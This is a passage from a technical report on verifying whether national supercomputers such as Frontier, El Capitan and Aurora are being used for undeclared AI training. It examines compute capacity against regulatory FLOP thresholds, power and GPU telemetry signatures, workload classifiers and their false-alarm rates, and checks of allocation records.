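| El Capitan | 100% | 8 days | 16 days | 96 days | 1.1 years |
| | 50% | 16 days | 32 days | 192 days | 2.2 years |
| | 10% | 80 days | 160 days | 2.6 years | 11 years |
| Aurora | 100% | 25 days | 49 days | 296 days | 3.4 years |
| | 50% | 49 days | 99 days | 1.6 years | 6.8 years |
| | 10% | 247 days | 1.4 years | 8.1 years | 34 years |
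| LineShine | 100% | 33 days | 66 days | 1.1 years | 4.5 years |
| | 50% | 66 days | 132 days | 2.2 years | 9.1 years |
| | 10% | 331 days | 1.8 years | 10.9 years | 45 years |

At 32% utilisation, a 10^25 FLOP training run takes about 5.7 million node-hours on Frontier, whatever share of the machine it uses. A verifier can compare that figure with the host's allocations.

The rows for a whole machine are probably too optimistic, because utilisation tends to fall as a run spreads over more chips. One reason is the size of the batches. In the trillion-parameter test, each copy of the model took up 512 half-chips and processed 1,600 samples of text per step. All of Frontier would hold 147 copies, which together would process about 235,000 samples per step. Batches that big risk the rising error described earlier, and the largest batch that Dash and colleagues knew of in training an open language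 model was about 8,000 samples.

If the host kept to 8,000 samples, each copy would get about 54. But the team had arranged each copy as a chain of 64 stages, each passing its results to the next, and such a chain only fills up if there are at least as many pieces of work as stages. With 54 samples fed through one at a time, some stages would always be idle and utilisation would drop well below 32%. A verifier therefore shouldn't assume that a utilisation figure measured on 4% of a machine will hold for all of it. This isn't a hard limit on what Frontier can do, because the 8,000 figure dates from 2023 and engineers could split the model differently.

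### Comparison with commercial AI sites

Epoch AI measures data centres in H100 equivalents, which its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines as the peak performance of one NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip. An H100 has a 16-bit peak of roughly 1,000 trillion operations a second, so the Frontier supercomputer's 14.4 exaflop/s equals about 14,000 H100 equivalents.

The conversion to H100s is rough. The table uses 16-bit speeds for the scientific machines, but according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Epoch compares chips by their 8-bit speed. El Capitan gets the same number either way, because its MI300A chips, like the H100, are twice as fast in 8 bits as in 16. Frontier's chips are no faster in 8 bits, so Epoch's method would count the machine as only about 7,000 H100s, about half its number in the table.

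The commercial figures come from Epoch AI's November 2026 data, and the figure for Huawei's site comes from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The last column uses 32% utilisation for every site.

| Site | H100 equivalents | Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,475,000 | 12 days |
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | 1,019,000 | 18 days |
| New Carlisle (Anthropic and Amazon) | 818,000 | 22 days |
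| Prometheus (Meta) | 770,000 | 23 days |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 769,000 | 24 days |
| Horinger (Huawei) | 81,000 | 223 days |
| El Capitan | 45,000 | 1.1 years |
| Frontier | 14,000 | 3.4 years |
| Aurora | at least 12,000 | 3.4 years |
| LineShine | 11,000 | 4.5 years |

Colossus 2 has about 33 times the computing capacity of El Capitan and 100 times that of Frontier. Horinger, a commercial site in Inner Mongolia, has more than seven times the capacity of LineShine.

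National machines have quickly fallen further behind the largest AI sites. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. When El Capitan took first place in the TOP500 in November 2024, it had nearly half the capacity of the largest AI site, which had about 100,000 H100 equivalents. El Capitan now has 3% of the largest site's capacity.

Epoch's numbers are estimates, largely from satellite images, permits and company statements, and some of them change a lot. On 6 November 2026, Epoch cut its estimate for another Huawei site, Wuhu, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100 equivalents, according to its *AI data centers updates*. The two largest sites together now come to about 2.5 million, up from the 2.1 million ITPro reported from Epoch earlier in the month. Epoch also warns in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that companies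 don't necessarily devote a whole site to one training run, so the times for the commercial sites are best cases. Even if Epoch had overestimated every site by a factor of two, the five largest would each have more than eight times El Capitan's capacity.

### What a national machine could and could not hold

At the same 32% utilisation, a year of uninterrupted training on the whole machine would take about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP on Frontier or Aurora, 4.6 × 10^26 on El Capitan and 1.1 × 10^26 on LineShine. A 90-day run would take about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP on Frontier or Aurora, 1.1 × 10^26 on El Capitan and 2.7 × 10^25 on LineShine.

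All four machines could therefore cross the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold within about a month if the host devoted the whole machine to the run. On an open machine like Frontier, the usual users would notice. Using a tenth of the machine would be much less conspicuous, but the run would take more than eight months on Frontier and almost a year on LineShine. El Capitan is the most worrying case because a tenth of it could reach the threshold in 80 days, and much of its work is secret, so outsiders wouldn't expect to see what was running.

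The 10^26 FLOP threshold in California and New York is harder to reach. El Capitan would need all its nodes for 80 days, or a tenth of them for more than two years. Frontier would need all its nodes for over eight months, leaving none for science. A government could order that, but a research group's ordinary allocation would be far too small. A single project could train a 10^23 FLOP model, since a tenth of Frontier could do it in two and a half days. A calculation based on the size of the machine therefore can't rule out a run of that size.

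None of the four machines could match the largest commercial runs. Grok 4, a 2025 model, would have taken more than a year to train on El Capitan and more than three years on Frontier. When Epoch launched its data-centre hub, it projected that if the growth in training runs continued, the largest run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100 equivalents. El Capitan would need almost 14 years to do what that many chips do in 90 days. A verifier could leave today's scientific supercomputers off the list if its only concern were a secret rival to the newest commercial models, but not if it were enforcing a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

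### Argonne's planned centre

These limits apply only to the present machines. In July 2026 Argonne, the laboratory that runs Aurora, asked companies and universities for ideas on a centre for science, engineering and medicine with computing on the scale of 100,000 GPUs (Smith 2026, *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*). NVIDIA has agreed to supply GPUs.

Smith doesn't name the GPU model. If the centre used NVIDIA's B300, a recent AI chip, each would equal about 2.5 H100s, based on Epoch's figures for a Meta site that has only B300s. The centre would then have about 250,000 H100 equivalents, more than five times as many as El Capitan and about a sixth as many as Colossus 2 has now.

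At 32% utilisation, the whole centre could reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, in a day and a half and 10^26 FLOP, the California and New York threshold, in about two weeks. A run the size of Grok 4's, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would take 72 days. A tenth of the centre would have more computing capacity than all of Frontier. It could cross the EU threshold in about two weeks and the 10^26 threshold in less than five months, while the other 90% served scientists as usual. At a centre this large, a run above 10^26 FLOP could fit within one large project and would no longer have to displace all other users.

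## What electricity and power data show

Frontier could train a model the size of GPT-4 in about 50 days if its host gave the run the whole machine. A verifier who suspects such a run can check the site's electricity use. Total power at the grid connection is the easiest to measure. A sensor on the circuit that feeds one rack (a cabinet of nodes) gives more detail, and telemetry from each chip gives the most. But the rack and chip data come from inside the building, where the host controls access and often the instruments.

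### The site meter

A meter at the grid connection measures only total power. Frontier draws 24.6 MW during the Linpack benchmark, so a reading of 25 MW there fits its declared work. The reading shows little more than that the machine is busy.

Power draw doesn't show how much arithmetic the chips are doing. *Exploring the Frontiers of Energy Efficiency using Power Management at System Scale* (Karimi, Maiterth and colleagues, 2024) describes a test program that ran on Frontier's GPUs and varied the number of operations for each byte fetched from memory. A GPU drew 380 watts when it fetched 16 bytes for every operation and so spent most of its time moving data, 540 watts when its memory and arithmetic units were both busy, and 420 watts when it did almost nothing but arithmetic. A simulation that keeps waiting for memory can therefore draw nearly as much power as a program that computes constantly.

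A verifier can still compare the total with the machine's ordinary use. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Liquid-cooled Supercomputers as Demonstrated at Exascale*, Brewer, Wojda and colleagues (2024) ran 183 days of Frontier's records, from September 2023 to March 2024, through a computer model that came within 5% of the measured power in three tests. Frontier averaged 16.9 MW, or 405 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day, and its daily averages ranged from 10.2 to 23.0 MW, with a standard deviation of 2.4 MW. Its measured power was 7.4 MW at idle, 21.3 MW in the main phase of Linpack and 27.4 MW at peak.

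At 405 MWh a day, ordinary use over 50 days would come to 20,250 MWh. A training run that drew as much power as Linpack, 21.3 MW, would use 25,560 MWh over the same 1,200 hours, about 26% more. Nobody has published the power draw of a long language-model run on all of Frontier, so the table also gives a lower and a higher case. The low case uses the component figures from Brewer and colleagues and assumes lightly loaded CPUs.

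| Assumed load for 50 days | Average power (MW) | Energy (MWh) | Compared with ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 16.9 | 20,250 | – |
| Training, GPUs averaging 300 watts | 15.7 | 18,800 | 7% less |
| Training at Linpack power | 21.3 | 25,560 | 26% more |
| Training at the machine's peak | 27.4 | 32,880 | 62% more |

The middle case is the most likely, since large training runs tend to keep the chips busy for most of each step. A single day at 21.3 MW would be unremarkable on Frontier, but 50 such days in a row would stand out against those six months. The host could still explain the sustained load as a large simulation campaign. A run using only a tenth of the machine would add about 0.4 MW, far less than the normal day-to-day variation.

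A normal electricity bill is also consistent with a sizeable training run. At the same energy per operation, the 20,250 MWh that Frontier uses in 50 days would be enough for about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training, which is above the EU threshold.

How well the comparison works depends on how steady the machine's power draw is. *Power-Aware Scheduling for Multi-Center HPC Electricity Cost Optimization* (2025) shows the draw of Frontier's compute nodes ranging from about 2 MW to more than 20 MW within March 2023. Since the idle machine draws 7.4 MW, many nodes were probably switched off at the low points. ARCHER2, the UK's national supercomputer, is much steadier. According to *Emissions and energy efficiency on large-scale high performance computing facilities* (2023), its compute cabinets averaged 3.22 MW over about five months, 95% of what they would draw with every node loaded. So replacing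 simulations with another heavy load there could raise the total only slightly.

A building's supply capacity is even less useful, because it can exceed the machine's peak draw. Summit, the machine before Frontier at Oak Ridge, had a peak of 13 MW in a 20 MW facility, according to *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (2026).

Treaty proposals often include energy monitoring. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest estimating a site's computing from its energy use, much as economists have used electricity data to question China's reported growth. They warn that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. A meter could expose violations such as undeclared hardware at a declared site. For example, the known machine at Frontier would not account for a reading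 of 40 MW.

### Swings in the load

A faster meter can also show how power use changes from second to second. In a large training run, thousands of chips each process their own examples, then all exchange results before any can start the next step. The chips do less while they wait, so their power use falls and rises together.

*EasyRider* (2026) reports that large clusters may shed 80 to 95% of their load within a fraction of a second at the end of each training step, every few seconds. Larger interruptions come every few minutes, when the run saves its state, restarts or hits a fault. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates that a step takes one to ten seconds on NVIDIA H100 clusters. On Frontier, a swing between idle and Linpack power would be about 14 MW. A swing during training would probably be smaller, but a meter with one-second readings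 would almost certainly record it.

A training run can resume after a crash from a saved state called a checkpoint. If the chips stop computing while they write the checkpoint, the electrical load drops sharply and then recovers quickly, as *Reshaping Checkpoint-Induced Power Variations Through Inference Workload Scheduling* (2026) describes.

Published accounts differ on the shape of power use during a training step. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), on detecting training from data that grid operators already collect, describes a brief spike in power while the nodes exchange results. *EasyRider* describes a drop at that point, as does *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (2025), which measured a 70-billion-parameter Llama model training on eight nodes. Differences in hardware or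 software may explain this. A verifier should look for a regular rhythm without requiring a particular shape.

A strong rhythm in the site's total power draw suggests that one job running in lockstep is using much of the machine, because the power swings of many small jobs that start at different times tend to average out. The rhythm doesn't show that the job is AI training, since a large simulation can also run in lockstep.

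A smooth load is even weaker evidence. Big power swings strain the grid, so AI companies have their own reasons to remove them. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that smooths the load of a very large training cluster and reports that it removed the training pulses completely. An honest operator could install something similar, so a verifier who finds no swings can't conclude that there is no training.

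### One sensor on a rack

Laboratories worried about users misusing their machines long before they worried about secret AI training. In 2014, researchers were caught mining cryptocurrency on a US National Science Foundation supercomputer. *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) cites this case and tests whether a laboratory could identify programs from their electricity use alone.

Researchers put one sensor on the power supply of a rack at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and recorded the current 120 times a second. The rack held 36 nodes, all with ordinary CPUs. The researchers ran 12 small benchmark programs that imitate scientific codes, 50 times each, and cut every recording into two-second windows. From each window they calculated 24 numbers, such as the maximum, the variation and the strength of different frequencies. They then trained a random forest (many decision trees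 that vote on the answer) to identify the program from these numbers.

The researchers measured the classifier's precision and recall. If it labels 100 recordings as program A and 90 of them are program A, its precision is 90%. If there were 120 recordings of program A, its recall is 75%, because it found 90 of them. The table shows the results with one program running at a time. Two programs finished too quickly for the method to work.

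| Program | What it imitates | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMG, GTC and MiniFE | Equation solver, plasma simulation, finite elements | 100% | 100% |
| SP | Fluid dynamics solver | 94% | 84% |
| BT | Fluid dynamics solver | 94% | 97% |
| LU | Fluid dynamics solver | 89% | 100% |
| MG | Multigrid solver | 100% | 55% |
| EP | Independent calculations | 51% | 76% |
| CG | Conjugate-gradient solver | 50% | 3% |
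| IS | Integer sort | 17% | 100% |

The classifier worked best on programs that drew a lot of power in a distinctive pattern. It often confused EP, which draws almost constant power, with CG and BT. It also mistook many other programs for IS, the sorting program.

A real rack usually runs several jobs at once. Copos and Peisert simulated this by adding recordings together, which is reasonable because the power of separate nodes adds up. Accuracy fell as they added programs, though the classifier still identified MiniFE with about 93% precision and recall alongside ten other programs. Large training runs might be easier to identify because they share fewer racks with other jobs. A run using a tenth of Frontier would fill more than seven racks, and if the scheduler put it on neighbouring nodes, most of those racks would run nothing else.

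The results from one cheap sensor are encouraging, but the method is still some way from being a test for hidden training. None of the programs was an AI model, and the rack had no GPUs. The classifier could recognize only the programs in its training set, and Copos and Peisert left the effect of different inputs and software versions for later work. They also excluded users who deliberately disguise their programs.

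Some closed laboratories already measure power at a similar level. On Sierra, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore, a meter on each 360-node section takes a reading every second, according to *Understanding Power and Energy Utilization in Large Scale Production Physics Simulation Codes* (2022). A foreign verifier would still need permission to read such a meter and some assurance that it was accurate.

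### Telemetry from the chips

GPU telemetry usually includes the share of time the chip is busy, which monitoring software calls "utilisation". The formula for training compute uses a different figure, the share of its peak speed that the chip reaches. A chip can be busy all the time and still do only a third of the arithmetic it is capable of.

Karimi and colleagues also collected three months of GPU power readings from Frontier's scientific jobs. The GPUs spent 29.8% of their hours at 200 watts or less, 49.5% between 200 and 420 watts, and 19.5% between 420 and 560 watts. They spent another 1.1% above 560 watts, a level they can sustain only briefly.

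If training kept its GPUs above 420 watts, a run on a tenth of Frontier would raise the share of GPU-hours above that level from about 21% to about 29%. That change would be much easier to see than the 0.4 MW the run would add to the site's total power. But a few large simulation projects could have the same effect, and Karimi and colleagues note that power alone can't distinguish all the operations a GPU performs.

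They also found that each scientific field tends to have its own pattern of power use. Jobs in some fields run mostly at high power, some mostly at low power, and some at several levels. A laboratory checking its own users would have good reason to look at a project that draws unusually high power in a field that normally uses little.

Argonne's Polaris supercomputer has 560 nodes with four NVIDIA A100 GPUs each. In *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs*, Cornelius, Cross and colleagues (2025) matched a year of its GPU readings, taken every five seconds, with the scheduler's job records by time and node. Each reading identified only the node, so the researchers needed the scheduler's records to tell whose job it belonged to.

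Most Polaris jobs used the GPUs lightly. A node's four GPUs together averaged about 400 watts out of a possible 1,600, and half of the 400 was idle power. About three-quarters of the jobs kept the GPUs busy for half of their runtime or less, and about 70% reserved no more than a quarter of the GPU memory. A large, well-tuned training run would look unusual on Polaris because it would keep every GPU busy and fill most of the memory for days.

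More than 90% of Polaris jobs had similar GPU utilization across all their nodes. Cornelius and colleagues suggest sampling one node, or a few, to represent a whole job. This would reduce monitoring overhead for a laboratory that trusts its users. A verifier that suspects deception should choose the nodes itself and check more than one.

### Recognising a neural network

Several teams have trained classifiers on this kind of data. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) set the task of identifying a neural network from one minute of GPU readings. They ran and labelled 3,430 jobs on an MIT machine with NVIDIA V100 GPUs. The jobs covered 26 classes of neural network, including image models such as ResNet and U-Net and language models such as BERT.

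Each sample contained 540 readings from seven sensors, which measured power, two temperatures, busy time for the processor and the memory, and used and free memory. Tang and colleagues trained their classifiers on 80% of the samples and tested them on the rest. The best, a random forest, identified the right class 93.02% of the time from a minute of data in the middle of a job. The same method was right 81.80% of the time on the first minute, possibly because loading data looks similar for every model.

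This is an impressive result, since some of the classes were versions of the same network. But all 26 classes were neural networks, so the test didn't measure whether a classifier can tell training from simulation. The classifier would have labelled a weather model as some kind of neural network, because it had no other label. The 93% may also be too high. One job could supply samples from several GPUs, and if these were in both the training and test sets, the classifier was partly tested on jobs it had already seen.

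Jain, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared AI with simulations in *Minos*. They grouped 18 AI, simulation and graph-analysis workloads by their behaviour to predict how programs would respond to a limit on the chips' speed. They measured power on AMD MI300X GPUs every one or two milliseconds and counted how often it approached or exceeded the chip's rated limit.

The groups did not separate AI from scientific computing. The group with the strongest power spikes contained image generation and Llama inference (running a finished model), together with the simulation codes LSMS, LULESH and LAMMPS. LULESH, which simulates fluids under shock, moved between groups when the problem size changed. Llama 2 training fell in a mixed group with ResNet training and two programs that combine AI with science.

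Jain and colleagues then grouped workloads by how heavily they used arithmetic units and memory on NVIDIA A100s. The memory-intensive group included a reduced-size version of Llama 2 training, LSMS (a materials simulation) and MILC (a particle-physics code). The compute-intensive group included Llama 2 inference, molecular dynamics and a turbulence simulation. *Minos* shows that training and simulation don't fall into two obvious groups, but it wasn't designed to detect training, and a classifier built for that purpose would probably do better.

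### What separates training from simulation

A verifier can look for four patterns, but each of them also appears in some simulations.

A training run does nearly the same work at every step, so its steps take about the same time. Simulation steps may be much shorter or longer, or change in length as the simulated system changes. The LSMS simulation has steps of tens of seconds and leaves the GPU nearly idle between bursts, unlike a typical language-model run. A simulation with equal steps of a few seconds would be much harder to distinguish from training. Training can also be uneven, as Zhai and colleagues found when their mixture-of-experts model sent too much work to some GPUs.

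All the nodes in a training run slow down and speed up together, so their power use rises and falls at the same time. This helps distinguish one large job from many small ones. It is less useful for distinguishing training from simulation, because simulations also have to pass results between nodes, and most jobs on Polaris behaved similarly across their nodes.

A training run periodically saves a checkpoint of its parameters and running averages, often with a visible drop in power. Long simulations also save checkpoints. The size of a checkpoint may distinguish the two better than its timing, but a power meter can't measure size.

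A large language model fills much of the GPU memory and constantly reads and writes it. Few jobs on Polaris did this, so a language model would stand out there. But a simulation with a very fine grid can also fill the memory, and memory-bound simulations also read and write it constantly.

The patterns are more useful together than separately. A job that keeps its GPUs busy, fills their memory and repeats the same four-second cycle for weeks deserves a closer look. The hardest simulations to distinguish from training are those that spend most of their time multiplying large matrices, as training does. Programs that combine simulation with a neural network are harder still to classify, because some of them do train the network.

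The instrument also has to take at least two readings per cycle to measure a rhythm. The table applies this rule to the measurements described above.

| Measurement | Time between readings | Shortest cycle it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier job data, Karimi and colleagues | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Polaris, Cornelius and colleagues | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Section meters on Sierra | 1 second | 2 seconds |
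| MIT Supercloud, Tang and colleagues | about 0.1 seconds | about 0.2 seconds |
| Berkeley rack, Copos and Peisert | 0.008 seconds | 0.017 seconds |

The Frontier data would not show the rhythm of training steps, which usually last between one and ten seconds, because the researchers combined the sensors' two-second readings into 15-second values. Some sensors also average the power before they report it. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) found that these sensors on Frontier's type of node smooth out short changes, which show up only when researchers calculate power from the chips' energy counters.

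### Hosts that want to mislead

The accuracy figures above come from data where the researchers knew what each job was and the people running the jobs had no reason to hide it, neither of which is true at a suspect site.

The classifier's 93% score on the MIT data shows how well it handles examples like those it learned from. A host trying to mislead it could run software it has never seen or change how a familiar program behaves, and the score doesn't show how often the classifier would fail in those cases. If a state were concealing the training, the host could also alter the readings before they reached the classifier.

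Two recent projects have tested classifiers on deliberately disguised workloads. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) assumes that the verifier can observe only the signal from the power supply. Its classifier first decides whether a workload is AI, then whether it is training or inference. The researchers started with 930 ordinary recordings and added recordings of disguised training. In one test, they trained the classifier on 510 recordings of disguised training, then tested it on a kind of disguise it hadn't seen. This is a better guide to performance at a suspect site than a random split of the recordings, though the researchers still chose all the disguises.

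The other project, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), found that readings NVIDIA GPUs already provide are enough to classify workloads without looking at the model or its data. The researchers published their code and asked others to defeat the classifier. That is the right way to test it, because a method that detects training under every known disguise may still fail against a new one.

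### False alarms

Even if the host is honest, a good classifier can produce more alarms than anyone could investigate, because hidden training runs are rare and ordinary jobs are common. Frontier completed an average of 1,575 jobs a day in the period that Brewer and colleagues studied. If one more job each day were part of a hidden training run, a classifier that detects 93% of training jobs and wrongly flags 7% of ordinary ones would raise about 110 false alarms a day and at most one correct one. These rates are illustrative and loosely based on the MIT result, which didn't measure false alarms on simulations.

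False alarms per day: 1,575 × 0.07 = 110

Correct alarms per day: 1 × 0.93 = 0.93

Share of alarms that are correct: 0.93 ÷ (0.93 + 110) = 0.8%

Fewer than one in a hundred alarms would point to the hidden run. The verifier can raise that share with a better classifier or by checking only jobs large enough to matter. The table assumes that the hidden job passes the size test, along with 20 ordinary jobs a day.

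| Jobs checked | False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,575 | 7% | 110 | 0.8% |
| All 1,575 | 0.1% | 1.6 | 37% |
| 20 large jobs | 7% | 1.4 | 40% |
| 20 large jobs | 0.1% | 0.02 | 98% |

The last column still assumes that a hidden run exists. If the verifier thinks the chance of that is only one in 100, an alarm in the last row has about a one in three chance of being correct. To limit false alarms, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* sets the threshold so that none of the ordinary recordings count as training, but a stricter threshold also makes real training easier to miss.

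Repeated alarms about the same project don't prove that it is hiding AI training either. Random errors would be scattered across many projects, but a simulation whose power use resembles training will set off the alarm each time it runs. Openly declared AI projects will also set it off, correctly, since they are training models. The verifier would then have to find out what the project was meant to do and compare the alarm with records of what it ran.

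## Checking a training run against allocation records

When a classifier flags a job, the verifier can look up which project was using the nodes and what its team had promised to do. The US Department of Energy publishes much of this information for Frontier and Aurora, including who received time and why. The verifier can also compare the total hours awarded with the hours the machine could provide in a year. A training run big enough to matter to a regulator should either appear among the awards or leave an unexplained gap of about its size between the two totals.

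### How the US laboratories grant time

The largest programme is INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment). It allocates up to 60% of the available node-hours on both machines, according to the *INCITE 2027 Call for Proposals* (2026) from the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which runs Frontier. Researchers anywhere in the world can apply, including those at companies. Specialist panels review the proposals over four months, and staff at the computing centres check whether the software is ready for the machine.

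OLCF (2026) reports that 143 proposals for 2026 requested more than 141 million node-hours, and 75 projects were successful. The published awards total about 70 million node-hours, about half the amount requested.

INCITE (2026) publishes a fact sheet for each project, listing the title, the lead investigator and collaborators, their institutions, the field, the machine, the node-hours and a summary of the research. For example, Daniel Jacobson of Oak Ridge has 750,000 node-hours on Frontier to fine-tune a 400-billion-parameter version of Llama 4 on biological data. Silvia Crivelli of Lawrence Berkeley has 700,000 to build a 100-billion-parameter model for the health records of US veterans. INCITE's *Call for Proposals* gives an expected award size of 500,000 to 2 million node-hours on each machine, and applicants must explicitly justify requests for more.

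The second programme is the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), named after the department's Advanced Scientific Computing Research office. It gets 10 to 30% of each machine for projects that serve the department's own mission. The DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals* estimates ALCC's share for July 2026 to June 2027 at 20 million node-hours on Frontier and 16 million on Aurora. Outside scientists review the proposals, but the department's programme managers select the projects. The Department of Energy's announcement of the 2025 awards mentions AI foundation models alongside nuclear fusion, so AI training is an accepted use under this programme too.

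The directors of the computing centres allocate most of the remaining time, about 10%. In a webinar on the 2027 call, INCITE (2026) included the centres' own strategic programmes in this share. The shares can change. OLCF's *Getting Started* puts the director's share of Summit, Frontier's predecessor, at about 10%, but in 2021 it was roughly 20%. A verifier should ask for a full list of the projects that receive this time, because the host chooses them.

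The Genesis Mission, an AI-for-science programme that the Trump administration launched in November 2025, gives research teams another route to high-performance computing. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports 278 team awards involving 342 institutions, with $250 million already allocated, but it gives the awards in dollars, not node-hours. To include them in its calculation, a verifier would have to ask how much computing each team received.

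### The 50-day run in node-hours

Frontier's capacity over a year and the size of the 50-day, GPT-4-sized run on the whole machine are:

9,408 nodes × 8,760 hours = 82.4 million node-hours a year

9,408 nodes × 24 hours × 50 days = 11.3 million node-hours

The table compares that run, and one that only just reaches the EU threshold, with some of INCITE's published 2026 awards. The figures for both runs are based on an assumed 32% utilisation.

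| Run or award on Frontier | Million node-hours | Share of the year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-sized training run, 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 11.3 | 13.7% |
| Training run at the EU threshold, 10^25 FLOP | 5.7 | 6.9% |
| Glotzer, simulated materials that behave like tissue | 1.4 | 1.7% |
| Amaro, simulation of HIV | 1.2 | 1.5% |
| Tajkhorshid, drugs and a transport protein | 1.2 | 1.5% |
| Mandell, fusion plant simulation | 1.1 | 1.3% |
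| Jacobson, biological language model | 0.75 | 0.9% |
| Crivelli, medical language model | 0.7 | 0.8% |

The GPT-4-sized run would need eight times the largest award. Even if Glotzer's project secretly spent all its hours on training, it would reach about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP at 32% utilisation, or 4.2 × 10^24 at the 55% that a company has achieved on other chips. Four of the Frontier awards are mainly for training large AI models: Jacobson's, Crivelli's, one for turbulence and one for plant images. Together they have 2.6 million node-hours, less than half what a run at the EU threshold would need.

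The programme's largest award, 3 million node-hours on Aurora, is for a declared language model project, AuroraGPT. The project, led by Rick Stevens of Argonne, aims to build models with 8 billion to 400 billion or more parameters. At the training speed assumed for Aurora earlier, the award is enough for about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If Aurora trains twice as fast, which its benchmark score allows, the award could come close to the EU threshold in a single year. A verifier would then need the project's actual training compute to tell whether a model had crossed the threshold.

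A 10^23 FLOP run would take only about 57,000 node-hours on Frontier, or 4% of Glotzer's award. A user could divert that much to undeclared training and still do most of the promised science, and the award list would not show it.

### A known run on Jean Zay

Lucie 7B, the French language model, is a useful test case because its developers published how much machine time it took. Its 574,564 GPU-hours were only about 5% of the annual budget of Jean Zay's H100 section, but its share was much higher during training. Spread over three months, those hours would keep about 260 of the section's 1,456 GPUs busy, or 18%. A verifier would therefore notice a run like this more easily in each user's monthly totals than in annual ones.

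If nobody had declared the Lucie training run, an annual balance of GPU-hours would probably have missed it. Running every GPU in the section for a year would provide 12.75 million GPU-hours, but *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* counts only about 11.39 million as effective, because the chips aren't always busy. The difference of 1.36 million GPU-hours is more than twice what Lucie used, so the run could have been hidden within it. For a run as big as Lucie, the verifier needs records for individual projects.

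### Hours that do not add up

For Frontier, the same kind of balance starts with the published 2026 fact sheets, which list at least 51 awards totalling 37.6 million node-hours. ALCC expects to allocate another 20 million. If that is the programme's maximum share of 30%, about 67 million node-hours are available in total, and the director's 10% share is about 6.7 million.

| Frontier, one year | Million node-hours |
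|---|---|
| All nodes, all hours | 82.4 |
| INCITE awards | 37.6 |
| ALCC estimate | 20.0 |
| Director's share (estimate) | 6.7 |
| Remainder | 18.1 |

The remainder is 22% of the year, more than enough for the GPT-4-sized run, but most of it was probably never available to allocate. A centre can't allocate every hour of the year, because nodes break, the machine needs maintenance, and the scheduler keeps some nodes idle until enough are free for a very large job.

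OLCF says Lux, a new AI machine at Oak Ridge, provides 3.5 million node-hours a year. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* calculates that it has roughly 504 nodes, which would give 4.4 million node-hours if they all ran all year. OLCF therefore offers about 79% of that total, close to the 78% that published awards and estimates come to on Frontier.

To find out what happened in the remaining hours, a verifier needs the delivered hours, meaning the node-hours that users' jobs consumed. The centres report on these hours each year. OLCF's operational assessment for 2024 has separate sections on the allocation programmes and the director's reserve. On Argonne's Polaris, the three programmes received about 4.1 million node-hours in 2024, or 84% of the calendar total.

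Users may receive more or fewer hours than they were awarded. If they consumed far more than the total awards, the verifier should ask who received the extra time. Innocent explanations include benchmarking and projects that kept running at low priority after using up their awards. Benchmarking all of Frontier for a day uses about 226,000 node-hours, so benchmarks alone would have to run for 50 days to account for the GPT-4-sized run.

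Projects may also use much less time than they were granted, for example because their software doesn't work at scale or a key researcher leaves. ALCC takes back a percentage of the unused hours in November and March and gives them to other projects, so a project's final total can legitimately differ from its published award. Long maintenance would also reduce the delivered hours, but the verifier can compare the host's maintenance dates with electricity meter readings. Readings of 20 MW, far above Frontier's idle draw, during three weeks of declared downtime would contradict those dates.

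Maintenance also takes too little time to explain a very large gap on a well-run machine. Polaris was available 97.7% of the time in 2024. At the same availability, Frontier would lose about 1.9 million node-hours a year, a sixth of what the GPT-4-sized run would use.

### Asking the scientists

If a state is concealing the run, the host could publish an allocation list that balances, because it writes the list itself. However, the scientists on the list know what they received and can tell a verifier how many node-hours they used. Most of them work at universities or other institutions outside Oak Ridge, and three of the Frontier awards have lead investigators in Australia or Spain.

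Suppose the host charged the whole 11.3 million node-hours to INCITE projects that did no work. The ten largest Frontier awards come to only 10.9 million, so at least 11 of the 51 projects would have to be false. If the verifier picked ten at random and contacted the investigators, the chance of reaching none of the 11 would be:

40/51 × 39/50 × … × 31/42 = 6.6%

Calling the investigators of ten projects would find at least one false project 93% of the time if they answered honestly, and calling five would do so 72% of the time. If the host instead took the hours evenly from every project, each would be 30% short, and almost any investigator the verifier called would know. The calculation doesn't help if the host charged the run to the director's share or to downtime, so those entries need separate checks.

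A very large run may also show up in requests for special scheduling. OLCF requires users to ask for longer run times or for a reserved block of nodes, and its Resource Utilization Council reviews these requests each week. A project that reserved thousands of nodes for weeks should have a matching request that gives a scientific reason.

### Projects with little to show

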